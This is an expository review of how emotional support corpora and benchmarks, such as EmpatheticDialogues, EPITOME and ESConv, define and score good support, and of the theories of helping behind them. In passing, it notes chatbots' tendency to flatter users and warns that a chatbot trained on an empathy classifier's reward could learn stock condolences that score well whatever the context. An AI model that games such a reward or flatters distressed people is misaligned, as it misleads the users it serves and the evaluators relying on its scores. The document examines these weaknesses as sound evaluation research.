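# What Emotional Support Datasets and Benchmarks Assume Good Support Looks Like

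## The corpora, the benchmarks and the theories of helping behind them

An emotional support dialogue system is a computer program that talks with a distressed person and tries to ease the distress or help with the problem behind it. The distressed person is called the seeker, and the person or program trying to help is called the supporter. Early systems used hand-written rules or small neural networks and could do little besides emotional support. Most of these conversations are now with large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

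Developers train support systems on corpora (collections of recorded or machine-written dialogues) and compare the systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule). Both depend on a view of what good support is, because someone has to decide which conversations are worth learning from, which features of a message to label and what earns a point. These decisions are often clearer in the worker instructions and the scoring formula than in a paper's introduction.

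### From a conversation to a score

Emotional support corpora are built from dialogue. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces ESConv (Emotional Support Conversation), a dataset of conversations between crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks through an online platform. One worker described a problem from their own life and another, after some training, tried to help. Other teams gather posts from peer-support forums or transcripts from online counselling services. A cheaper method is to generate the dialogues entirely with language models. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes ServeForEmo, a corpus of 3,700 dialogues in which one model plays the seeker, a second chooses what kind of message should come next, and a third writes it.

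An annotation scheme is a set of defined labels that people or models attach to messages. ESConv labels every supporter message with one of eight support strategies, such as Question, Reflection of Feelings or Providing Suggestions, and the supporter had to pick the strategy before writing the message. Other corpora label the seeker's emotion or how much empathy a reply expresses.

In training, the system reads the conversation so far, x, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the reply the supporter gave, y, becomes more probable. It writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

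P(y | x) = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A system that also learns strategies first predicts a strategy s and then writes a reply to fit it:

P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × ∏ P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Either way, the recorded supporter's reply counts as the right answer. Developers who start from a large language model sometimes skip training on the corpus and instead give the model instructions or a few examples. They then use the corpus mainly for testing.

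*PRCCF* (2026) presents a new support system and evaluates it in the usual way. It uses 80% of ESConv for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Software measures how often the system predicts the recorded strategy, how well it predicts the recorded words (perplexity), and how many words and phrases its reply shares with the reference reply, the one in the corpus. BLEU and ROUGE are the standard formulas for that overlap. Human raters also compare the system's replies with a rival system's on 100 test dialogues.

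Some newer benchmarks use language models to evaluate emotional support systems. An LLM judge scores replies, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A simulated seeker, a model that plays a distressed person, chats with the system while the benchmark tracks the character's emotions.

Developers can also use a score as a training reward, which teaches the system to produce more of whatever the score measures. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a system whose developers used the emotion intensity ratings in ESConv this way.

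### How many people turn to language models for support

This matters more now that more people talk to these systems about their troubles. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in November 2025, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many, 19.8%, reported counselling from a mental health professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody. 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that the high rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

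The share is lower among US adults of all ages, at 10% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). It falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Surveys elsewhere range from under 3% to a third, and much of the spread probably comes from researchers asking different groups about different uses. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for mental health support. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam fits RAND's wording, but might not think of it as mental health support. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a British survey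 of 2,028 people, 33% of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. That figure includes companionship and social interaction, and only 4% did so daily.

The share is higher in surveys of people who already use the technology. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) finds 31% among regular users. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports nearly a third of adult users, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

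Conversation logs give even smaller numbers, because the same person may use a chatbot for work all day and for comfort once. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of conversations, according to ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*. A later Anthropic study of a million conversations found requests for personal guidance in about 6%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, but that category includes questions about whether to take a job or move to a new city.

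Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Bentley (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI estimate that roughly 1.2 million weekly users indicate a suicide plan or intent.

### The main corpora and benchmarks

Newer benchmarks differ from the older corpora mostly in who supplies the conversation and who decides whether it went well. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had eleven adults hold 200 conversations with language models whose names they did not know. After each conversation, the participants reviewed it turn by turn, marking their own moods, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. The benchmark then scores other models on how well they predict those answers. Sentient Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark used in *User-Aware Active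 Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), replaces human participants with a simulated seeker that has changing emotions and private thoughts. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tests whether a system can remember and use what a seeker said in earlier conversations, since real support often runs over days or weeks.

| Name | Year | Who produced the conversations | What the labels record | What counts as success | Described by |
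|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2019 | Crowdworkers | The speaker's emotion | A reply close to the recorded one, which raters find empathetic, relevant and fluent | Lee and colleagues |
| EPITOME | 2020 | Members of the peer-support site TalkLife and of Reddit | Ways of expressing empathy in a reply | Stronger expression of each | Liu and colleagues |
| ESConv | 2021 | Crowdworkers, with trained supporters | Strategy; the seeker's problem, emotion and its intensity | For a conversation, lower intensity at the end; for a system, overlap with the reference reply and users' preference | Liu and colleagues |
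| ExTES | 2024 | ChatGPT, with ESConv as the seed | 16 strategies in 36 scenarios | Quality comparable to ESConv in human ratings | Lee and colleagues |
| Sentient Eval | 2025 | A simulated seeker and the system under test | The simulated seeker's emotions | A simulated seeker who feels better | *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* |
| AttuneBench | 2026 | Eleven adults and eight language models | Participants' moods, judgements and preferred replies | Correct prediction of the participants' answers | Lubrano and colleagues |
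| MentalHealthBench | 2026 | OpenAI, with more than 80 licensed experts | Quality of the reply | A helpful and safe reply by expert-informed standards | OpenAI |

ESConv has an outsized place in this list. The review by Lee and colleagues began with 1,332 papers and kept 146, published between 2020 and May 2024. It left out studies of clinical effectiveness and user experience, so it covers how researchers build these systems. The review treats ESConv as a separate strand and closely examines eight papers that use it. All eight report perplexity and BLEU, and most also report which of two systems people preferred. Of the ten papers on large language models that the review examines, another two use ESConv. EmpatheticDialogues, an older dataset, was more common in the most-cited earlier work, where seven of the top ten papers used it.

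By June 2025 Google Scholar listed 330 citations of the ESConv paper. Citations are weak evidence of use, but researchers have also used ESConv to generate other corpora. One team trained a model on 100 ESConv samples and had it continue conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, which produced the 65,000 dialogues of AugESC. Another had ChatGPT generate more dialogues from ESConv examples, which resulted in the 11,000 dialogues of ExTES. A developer can therefore train a system on ESConv's assumptions about support without using ESConv directly.

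The dataset is still in use. The 2021 paper describes 1,053 conversations, and *PRCCF* (2026) uses a version with 1,300. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which compares real counselling dialogues with synthetic ones, labels every corpus in the study with the same eight strategies. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) observes that most earlier work treats support as predicting one strategy per turn and then writing a reply to match.

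### Theories of helping

A theory of helping explains which of a helper's behaviours benefit a distressed person, and why. Developers do not always start from one. Lee and colleagues cite a review of 69 studies of language models in psychotherapy, only 32.8% of which built an established theory into their method. But the labels and rubrics repeatedly draw on seven bodies of thought, sometimes by name.

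Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy, held that people change when a therapist is genuine with them, accepts them unconditionally and accurately understands how they see things. He thought clients also had to notice these attitudes in the therapist. In his approach the client leads, and he warned against steering, diagnosing and judging because each replaces the client's view of the problem with the therapist's.

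In Clara Hill's helping skills model, the helper guides the seeker through three stages, roughly in order. In exploration, the seeker lays out the problem. In insight, they come to understand it in a new way, and in action, they use that understanding to decide what to do. Each stage has its own helping skills. Advice given too early may miss the problem. ESConv adapts the model, replacing insight with comforting.

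Brant Burleson studied how friends and relatives comfort people, and also used the term "person-centred", but in his own sense. A highly person-centred message acknowledges the other person's feelings, invites them to say more and helps them make sense of what they feel. Sympathy and distraction rank lower. Messages that deny or criticise the feeling ("it's only a job") rank lowest, and Burleson counts them as the least helpful.

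Motivational interviewing began as a way to talk with problem drinkers. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed it, assume that a person who has reason to change often already half wants to. The counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers, so that the person voices their own reasons for changing. The counsellor must resist the "righting reflex", the urge to correct and persuade, because an ambivalent person tends to respond by arguing against change.

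Cognitive behavioural therapy, which owes much to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, traces distress to people's behaviour and their appraisals, or interpretations, of events. A therapist helps the client check a belief such as "everyone at work despises me" against the evidence and try new behaviour between sessions. Reassurance may keep the problem going if it leaves the belief unexamined or helps the client avoid what they fear.

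Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell argued in 1990 that no kind of support is best in every situation. Their theory of optimal matching holds that information and practical help work best when the seeker can do something about the problem, while comfort works best when they can't, such as after a death. The same advice may therefore be welcome in one conversation and hurtful in another.

Research on interpersonal emotion regulation looks at how people change one another's feelings. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) draw on it in *What Users Cannot See* to separate comfort, which targets the feeling, from help in seeing the situation differently, which targets the appraisal. A related literature covers co-rumination, in which two people go over a problem again and again, each confirming how bad it is. They can feel close and supported while the distress grows.

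In most of these accounts, the helper listens first, but the accounts differ on what should come next. Suppose a seeker writes that a friend ignored her message out of spite. Rogers would have the helper stay with how much it hurts. Beck would eventually have the helper ask what else might explain the silence, and Cutrona and Russell would ask whether she can do anything about it. If a scoring rule rewards only one of these responses, a supporter who gives another will lose marks even if they do it well.

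### Process, outcome and validity

A process measure rates what the supporter does, while an outcome measure rates how the seeker fares. The sample conversation in Liu and colleagues' paper contains both. The strategy labels beside the supporter's messages are process data. The drop in the seeker's own rating of emotional intensity, from 5 out of 5 before the chat to 2 after it, is an outcome. The stars that ESConv's seekers gave for helpfulness during the chat are harder to classify because they come from the seeker but rate the supporter. They are best read as a process measure.

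Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. Chi and colleagues asked lay raters to identify endorsement in a language model's replies. Endorsement means agreeing with a seeker's appraisal, as distinct from accepting that the seeker's feelings are understandable. The majority vote caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained annotators had identified. A benchmark that published the lay votes as its "endorsement rate" would miss the other 40%, so the score would not fully measure endorsement.

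Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, here benefit to the seeker. To check it, researchers could score several systems on a benchmark, randomly assign distressed people to them and ask a month later how they are doing. If people do better with the higher-scoring systems, the score has predictive validity. A two-week trial of Woebot in 2017 found a fall in self-reported depression symptoms, but a trial of a single chatbot cannot show whether higher-scoring systems help people more.

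A score can have the first kind of validity without the second. A labelling scheme might identify reflections of feeling without error, but the number of reflections in a chat might be unrelated to how the seeker feels a month later.

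## Support as a reply that shows empathy: EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME

Before ChatGPT, two projects did much to make empathy something computers could learn and benchmarks could measure. EmpatheticDialogues is a corpus of short conversations about emotional experiences. EPITOME is an annotation scheme for rating how much empathy a written reply expresses, and it comes with a labelled corpus. In both, a good reply shows that the supporter understands what the other person feels.

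Both are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still build on them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) takes its rating questions from both. *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces KardiaBench, a benchmark that combines the situations in EmpatheticDialogues, which came from crowdworkers in 2018, with 671 profiles from an online personality forum. One language model played the person with the problem, a second replied, and a third judged each reply and could send it back for up to five attempts. The benchmark's idea of a good reply therefore comes mostly from a rubric and GPT-4o.

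### How crowdworkers made EmpatheticDialogues

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) wanted chatbots to respond better when people talk about their lives in ordinary conversation. They describe this skill as "understanding and acknowledging any implied feelings". Emotional support was not their main aim, and only half of the dataset's 32 emotion labels name plainly unpleasant feelings. The others include "proud", "content" and "nostalgic".

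The team hired 810 US crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The collection had four steps:

1. A worker chose an emotion label from a short list. After the first rounds, the list contained only labels that workers had neglected, so the final spread is fairly even, from 5.1% for "surprised" to 1.9% for "faithful".
2. The worker wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way.
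3. The software paired two workers for two short chats. In each chat one of them, the speaker, talked about their situation and the other, the listener, responded.
4. Each chat ran for four to eight messages.

The listener saw neither the label nor the written description, and had to work out the feeling from what the speaker said. According to the paper's paraphrase of the instructions, workers had to "describe in a few sentences a situation based on a feeling label" and be empathetic. The paper mentions no training for listeners. The researchers checked random samples from the busiest workers, and after about 10,000 conversations they limited those workers to 100 conversations each. Everyone had to take a turn as listener, so the researchers did not select people who were good at it.

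The resulting dataset has 24,850 conversations averaging 4.31 messages each, so the listener gets about two replies. In one conversation, the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night. The listener answers, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The speaker says that not knowing is what worries them, and the listener says they are sorry and wish they could help. In another, the speaker is late with the rent and dreads phoning the landlord. The listener replies, "Oh no, I've been there done that too many times." These replies are decent, but they teach a system only what a friendly stranger might say in the first minute of a conversation.

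To compare systems, 221 workers rated single replies from 1 to 5 on three criteria. For empathy, they judged whether the replies "show understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience". For relevance, they judged whether the replies were on-topic and "appropriate to the conversation". For fluency, they judged whether they could understand the replies and whether the language seemed accurate.

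A model trained only on Reddit conversations scored 2.31 for empathy. Further training on EmpatheticDialogues raised this to 3.25, while the human listeners' own replies scored 4.19. One of the stronger systems, which picked its replies from a stock of existing ones, scored 3.71. Adding an automatic guess at the speaker's emotion raised its score to 3.93. Adding a guess at the topic instead, from a program trained to sort newsgroup posts, raised it to 4.03. The gap between 3.93 and 4.03 is within the margin of error, so topic may not be more useful than emotion, but the score rose without any added information about feelings. This suggests that raters were partly responding to something other than emotional understanding. A reply that fits the subject may come across as more understanding.

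### Can anyone show that a conversation is empathetic?

Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, audited the corpus and found problems at each stage. Rashkin and colleagues say they took their labels from five earlier works on emotion, but seven of the labels appear in none of them: "anticipating", "caring", "confident", "faithful", "prepared", "sentimental" and "trusting". It is hard to see "prepared" as an emotion. The seven labels account for about 19% of the training conversations. Most of that material is of little use for training a support system, which can learn little about distress from a chat with someone who feels ready for an exam.

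The audit also found that 1,015 of 19,306 situation descriptions (5%) contain the exact emotion label, or 11% if close synonyms count. Debnath and Conlan conclude that in these cases the workers already knew the emotion they were supposed to infer. They write that both workers saw the description, but Rashkin and colleagues say the listener did not. Speakers do often open with nearly the same words, so some listeners will have seen the label anyway. This seems a small problem, because people who are scared often say so. When Rashkin and colleagues removed the descriptions that contained the label, their best program's accuracy at guessing the emotion fell only from 48% to 45%.

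The shortness of the chats is a more serious problem. EmpatheticDialogues conversations average 4.3 turns, compared with 7.9 in DailyDialog and 7.4 in Persona-Chat, two other small-talk corpora. Listeners also write less than speakers, averaging 11.6 words a message against 18.8. Debnath and Conlan point out that the corpus shows empathy only towards a single past incident, with a single emotion that does not change. This leaves little room for a speaker whose anger turns out to be grief, or for a listener who guesses wrong and has to recover.

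Their main argument is that empathy is a response to someone's emotions in a particular context, so it is not a property of text, and there is "no existing method to validate whether an exchange is empathetic". If so, nobody can show that EmpatheticDialogues is more empathetic than any other corpus. They propose an "incidental empathy hypothesis", that ordinary small-talk corpora are just as empathetic as those built to show empathy.

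The argument is a sound objection to scoring a reply on its own, since "I'm sorry to hear that" is kind after a bereavement but absurd after a promotion. It is weaker when the scorer reads the whole exchange. Debnath and Conlan define empathy in conversation as identifying emotional cues, putting them in context and responding appropriately, and a scorer who sees both sides can check at least some of that.

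A listener's understanding can be checked against the speaker's own account. Psychologists do this when they measure empathic accuracy. An observer writes down what they think another person was thinking and feeling, and the psychologists compare it with what that person reported. EmpatheticDialogues was well suited to this method because it includes the speaker's emotion label and description, which the listener never saw. After each chat, the researchers could have asked the listener to name the speaker's emotion. A correct answer would not prove that the listener responded well, but it would help separate the listeners who understood from those who only sounded nice. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, knew of no language-processing research that had tried the method.

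The incidental empathy hypothesis can also be tested, and one of Rashkin and colleagues' experiments comes close. They had the same model choose replies first from Reddit and then from EmpatheticDialogues, without further training. The empathy rating rose from 2.82 to 3.45, so EmpatheticDialogues does contain more of what raters recognise as empathy than Reddit does. But the relevance rating rose by almost as much, from 3.03 to 3.55, and Reddit is a weak baseline. A fair test would have people rate replies from EmpatheticDialogues, DailyDialog and Persona-Chat without knowing which dataset each reply came from.

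*A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) assumes that almost all the dialogues in the corpus are empathetic and derives its categories of empathetic response from them. If Debnath and Conlan are right, some of those categories may just describe polite small talk.

### EPITOME's three scales

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) specified what raters should look for instead of asking for an overall impression. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt existing empathy scales, several made for face-to-face therapy, to short written replies. They used pairs of posts, each a seeker's message and one reply to it, from the peer-support network TalkLife and 55 mental health forums on Reddit.

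EPITOME has three scales, and a reply scores 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each. The examples below are replies to a seeker who writes, "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Scale | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | Hints at the feeling: "Everything will be fine" | Names it: "I feel really sad for you" |
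| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences | Mentions understanding: "I understand how you feel" | Specifies it: "This must be terrifying", or describes a similar experience |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences the seeker has not stated | Generic: "What happened?" | Specific: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores zero on all three EPITOME mechanisms, as does a fact about meditation or an insult. This makes sense if the aim is to measure only empathy. But if a developer treats the total as a measure of good support, useful advice counts the same as abuse. Cutrona and Russell would reject that, because they held that practical help suits problems the seeker can act on.

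Sharma and colleagues trained their annotators more thoroughly than is usual for crowdwork. They recruited eight freelancers, who began with ten practice examples and automatic feedback. Each then had a phone call with the researchers, labelled 20 trial pairs and got comments on the results. The team let two workers go at this stage and spot-checked the others later. The corpus has 10,143 labelled pairs. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.60 in earlier studies of empathy in face-to-face therapy. However, Kumar and colleagues later found low agreement among experts on two of the three scales.

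In an invented example, a seeker writes, "Dad moved into the care home on Monday. Last night I slept eight hours for the first time in two years, and I feel sick about it." A supporter replies, "I'm so sorry. It sounds as if you're relieved, and you hate yourself for it. How are you doing today?"

"I'm so sorry" explicitly expresses concern, so the reply scores 2 for emotional reactions. The second sentence names feelings that the seeker only implied, so it scores 2 for interpretations. The question is generic, so it scores 1 for explorations; "Are you worried that he feels abandoned?" would have scored 2. The total is 5 out of 6.

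Suppose the supporter adds that many homes let families come for meals, so she could have dinner with her father on Sundays. The total score stays the same, although this sentence might help her most. If the second sentence had instead been "It must be awful to know you abandoned him," it would still name an inferred feeling and could still score 2. But it would also agree with the seeker's harshest judgment of herself, and EPITOME has no label for that.

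### What seekers did with empathic replies

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier (a program that assigns labels) on their corpus and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife interactions. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Seekers gave 45% more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies with no empathy. They were also 79% more likely to follow a supporter within a day of a reply if it scored at least 1 rather than 0.

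Replies with strong explorations, by contrast, got 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers. This is to be expected, since people usually answer a question rather than "like" it. But a system trained to get likes would probably stop asking questions.

These are correlations, and perhaps supporters who write warm replies also choose seekers who are already friendlier. A like is a reaction to the supporter, and it does not show that the seeker felt better.

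In a small trial, three computer science students with no training in counselling used automatic feedback to rewrite low-scoring replies, and the average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One reply changed from "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start" to "I'm sorry that today sucks, but tomorrow is a fresh start." The new version is kinder, but the feedback had suggested wording such as "This must be terrible", so the trial also shows how much a few stock phrases can raise the score.

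### Stock phrases that score well anywhere

Other teams have used EPITOME's classifier to build and evaluate dialogue systems, so it is important that the classifier takes into account the seeker's message as well as the reply. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, tested this with 1,000 small-talk conversations and 1,000 conversations about technical problems with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They added a stock sentence, such as "I know how you feel" or "What happened?", to each reply, usually where it made no sense.

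The classifier wrongly detected emotional reactions and explorations in almost every reply. It found emotional reactions in 997 of the small-talk replies and 992 of the technical ones, and explorations in 969 and 994. It found interpretations less often, in 695 and 444, but those counts rose to 990 and 989 when the researchers used "I feel the same way" every time.

The original paper contains a hint of this. When Sharma and colleagues hid the seeker's post from the classifier, its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, though a stricter measure that gives rare labels equal weight fell by 8 points for explorations on Reddit. Human supporters seldom offer condolences for good news, so the classifier could do well on their replies while mostly ignoring the seeker's post. This is riskier with a chatbot, because if developers use the classifier as a training reward, the chatbot can learn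 to offer condolences whether or not they fit.

The finding also makes the TalkLife results harder to interpret, because the same classifier supplied the labels. Seekers may like replies that show an understanding of their problem, replies that contain "I'm sorry", or quite possibly both, but the data don't show which.

Human ratings have a similar weakness if each rater sees only one reply. In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) imagine a program that answers good news with "I'm happy to hear that" and bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that". Spread across many raters, its replies would all seem empathetic, relevant and fluent, but anyone who talked to it for five minutes would find it infuriating.

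Real systems were not far from this. One that Rashkin and colleagues tested responded to "Someone came to my door with a gun the other day" with "I'm glad to hear that." The 2024 paper surveyed 21 systems, 13 of which used EmpatheticDialogues, and examined nine in detail. Human listeners produced 5,201 distinct reply patterns for 5,255 prompts. Three of the nine systems produced fewer than 1,000, and the most repetitive produced 795. All nine also wrote less specific replies than people did. These systems are much weaker than today's language models, so the figures are out of date, but the flaw in the rating method remains.

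The measures that Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues offer instead also contain assumptions. One compares the emotional intensity of the words in the prompt and the reply, and treats a smaller gap as better, so a supporter who replies calmly to a panicking seeker would score poorly. The researchers say that their measures would need a human study before anyone used them as a benchmark.

### Felt, understood, expressed and perceived empathy

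Part of the trouble is that "empathy" can mean four things. A supporter who reads the message about the care home might feel sad, which is felt empathy (psychologists call it emotional or affective empathy). They might work out that the seeker feels guilty about being relieved, which is understanding, or cognitive empathy. They might put either the feeling or the understanding into words, which is expressed empathy. The seeker might feel understood, which is perceived empathy. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a tired counsellor may understand the seeker but feel nothing, and a seeker may read a heartfelt message as pity.

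Lahnala and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on empathy in language processing and found that 28 gave a vague definition or no explicit one. In 19 papers, the evaluation was a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, and only 8 rated emotional and cognitive aspects separately. According to the review, many systems try to detect an emotion and reply in a matching tone. Lahnala and colleagues question whether this is enough, because people sometimes play down what they feel, so the emotion in the text may not be the one that matters. They also cite a study in which human listeners often responded to sadness and anger with questions instead of matching the tone.

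EPITOME covers understanding as well as emotion, but Sharma and colleagues state that they measure expressed empathy, and they acknowledge in a footnote that seekers may perceive something different. They did not ask seekers because doing so is difficult and ethically risky with people in distress, and because psychotherapy researchers often accept expressed empathy as a substitute, since it correlates with good outcomes. That was a reasonable choice for a study of forum posts, but Rogers thought it essential that the client notice the therapist's understanding, and EPITOME does not measure that.

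Scales with "perceived empathy" in the name do not always measure what the seeker perceived. Kumar and colleagues used one on which annotators rate how far a reply "would make the discloser feel understood", which is an outsider's guess about the seeker. AttuneBench comes closer because it asked the participants themselves.

Judging a chatbot by felt empathy also raises the question of whether it can feel anything. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) avoids this question by defining "digital empathy" as "the component of empathy that the system behavior demonstrates". Evaluators can use this definition because behaviour is all they can see, but how the seeker perceives that behaviour is a separate question.

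In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on one empathy task helps it with another, as it should if the datasets measure roughly the same thing. They used 18 tasks from nine datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME. For all 306 ordered pairs, they trained a model on one task and then on a second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. Significant gains were rare, and significant losses were much more common. EPITOME's three tasks belong to a group that the researchers call abstractions, because the labels reduce a complex idea to none, weak or strong. With full training data, training first on another task did not help with any task in this group.

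This does not prove that the datasets measure different things, because they also differ in source and style. But two features predicted the results better than dataset size or text similarity: how detailed a dataset's definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. The researchers suggest asking what a system is for and whether a more specific word than "empathy" would describe it. The psychologists Hall and Schwartz give the same advice about everyday use of the word.

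*The Little Black Box*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, attributes some of the disagreement about empathy to researchers who simplify or ignore the situation in which it occurs. Its examples include a grieving friend and a partner who is frustrated with something you did. The second is a lot harder, and it is largely missing from these datasets. The listener in EmpatheticDialogues is a stranger with no part in the story, and the same is usually true of a supporter who answers a post on TalkLife or Reddit.

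### A warm reply that misreads the problem

Lahnala and colleagues reprint a motivational interviewing conversation from Miller and Rollnick's textbook. The patient has had a heart attack and avoids exercise. The patient says recent test results were good, but "It just scares me when I feel pain like that." The counsellor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The patient begins to wonder aloud whether avoiding activity makes sense, and by the end plans to do a little more.

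The counsellor could instead have said, "I'm so sorry you're in pain. That must be exhausting. Is it keeping you awake at night?" This reply is warmer, but it responds to the pain itself, when the patient's problem is fear of what the pain might mean.

By EPITOME's definitions, the warm reply earns full marks: 2 for the explicit concern, 2 for naming a feeling and 2 for a specific question. The counsellor's actual reply scores only for interpretations, where it gets 2. Annotators see the seeker's post, so a careful one might notice the misreading. But under the instructions, "conjectures or speculations about the seeker's experiences" count as one way to communicate an understanding, and they don't have to be right.

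The EmpatheticDialogues question is better in principle, because a reply that misreads a feeling can't show understanding of it. But a rater who sees only a few lines of text may not know what the person feels, and will probably prefer the reply that sounds more caring.

The warm reply has the advantage of ending with a question, which lets the patient say that the pain isn't really the issue. A good supporter will then change course. Some people would also rather have concern than precision, and the counsellor's brief reflection might seem cold from a stranger on a forum. The misreading does more damage if the supporter persists with it, spending the next ten messages on how to sleep through pain.

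Benchmarks can catch the cruder mistakes by keeping a reply the same and changing its context. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues suggest including cases such as a seeker who announces a promotion and a supporter who answers, "That's terrible, I'm sorry." *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process speech, applies a similar idea to what the seeker says. It places the same recorded utterance in different contexts and pairs the same words and context with different tones of voice, so a system that reacts only to the words will do badly.

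The heart patient is a harder case because either reply would suit someone who had just said those words. To show which one fits this patient, a benchmark would need the patient's own account of what was wrong.

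## Support as the right skill at the right stage: ESConv

Liu and colleagues built ESConv on the view that empathy is only one part of emotional support. A supporter also has to find out what the problem is and help the seeker cope with it, and timing matters. They also argue that people are not naturally good at this, so a corpus of chats between untrained strangers, such as EmpatheticDialogues, contains few examples worth copying. They based their account of what a trained supporter does on Clara Hill's helping skills model, but left out much of its middle stage.

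### Hill's three stages

In *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Challenges*, Chui, Hill and colleagues (2014) gave psychology students a written case that shows how the stages differ. The client's partner of two years has just ended the relationship, and the client is shocked, can't concentrate and is avoiding friends. The client then says they had been planning to leave him soon and had told him they didn't want anything permanent.

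In the exploration stage, the helper asks open questions, restates what the client says and reflects feelings. This helps the client talk freely and trust the helper. One reflection that the researchers rated highly described the client as "surprised and almost devastated".

The insight stage is about why the client feels and acts this way. One skill is the challenge, in which the helper points out a contradiction or a harmful belief that the client has not noticed or does not want to change. A highly rated example was "Your actions seem to be contradicting your thoughts." Another is interpretation, in which the helper offers a possible explanation, perhaps that the client planned to leave first to avoid being left. A third, immediacy, means talking about what is happening between helper and client. Hill reasons that people have to notice a pattern before they can understand where it came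 from, and that understanding it helps them change.

In the action stage, a client who has realised that they keep people at a distance might decide to ring the friends they have been avoiding. Without that insight, they might plan only how to concentrate and get better grades.

Hill does not insist on a fixed order, and a helper can go back to an earlier stage when the client needs it.

### Why ESConv replaced insight with comforting

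Liu and colleagues define comforting as "providing support through empathy and understanding". They dropped the insight stage because it usually requires the supporter to reinterpret the seeker's behaviour and feelings, which is "both difficult and risky" for someone without much experience. They single out challenging the seeker as too hard for an average person. They also wanted ESConv to resemble help from a friend or relative more than professional counselling, and they thought some of Hill's skills unsuitable for a computer system without professional supervision.

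The research on training suggests that they were right about crowdworkers. Chui and colleagues took 103 students who had already spent half a semester on exploration skills and taught them to challenge in two sessions of two hours each. Judges scored the students' written challenges from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.85 at the start of the course to 1.21 after the exploration training and 1.77 after the training in challenges. The students learned to write a decent challenge fairly quickly, but they had far more preparation than crowdworkers get.

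Challenging a client is also easy to do badly. One response that scored 0 told the heartbroken client that they should have been prepared for life without him because they had planned to break up. Students' confidence in their ability to challenge was unrelated to the quality of what they wrote, and nobody tested them with real clients. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) compares these results with similar studies of immediacy and interpretation. Students' confidence rose a lot for all three skills, but the paper does not claim that they could use the skills as well as experts.

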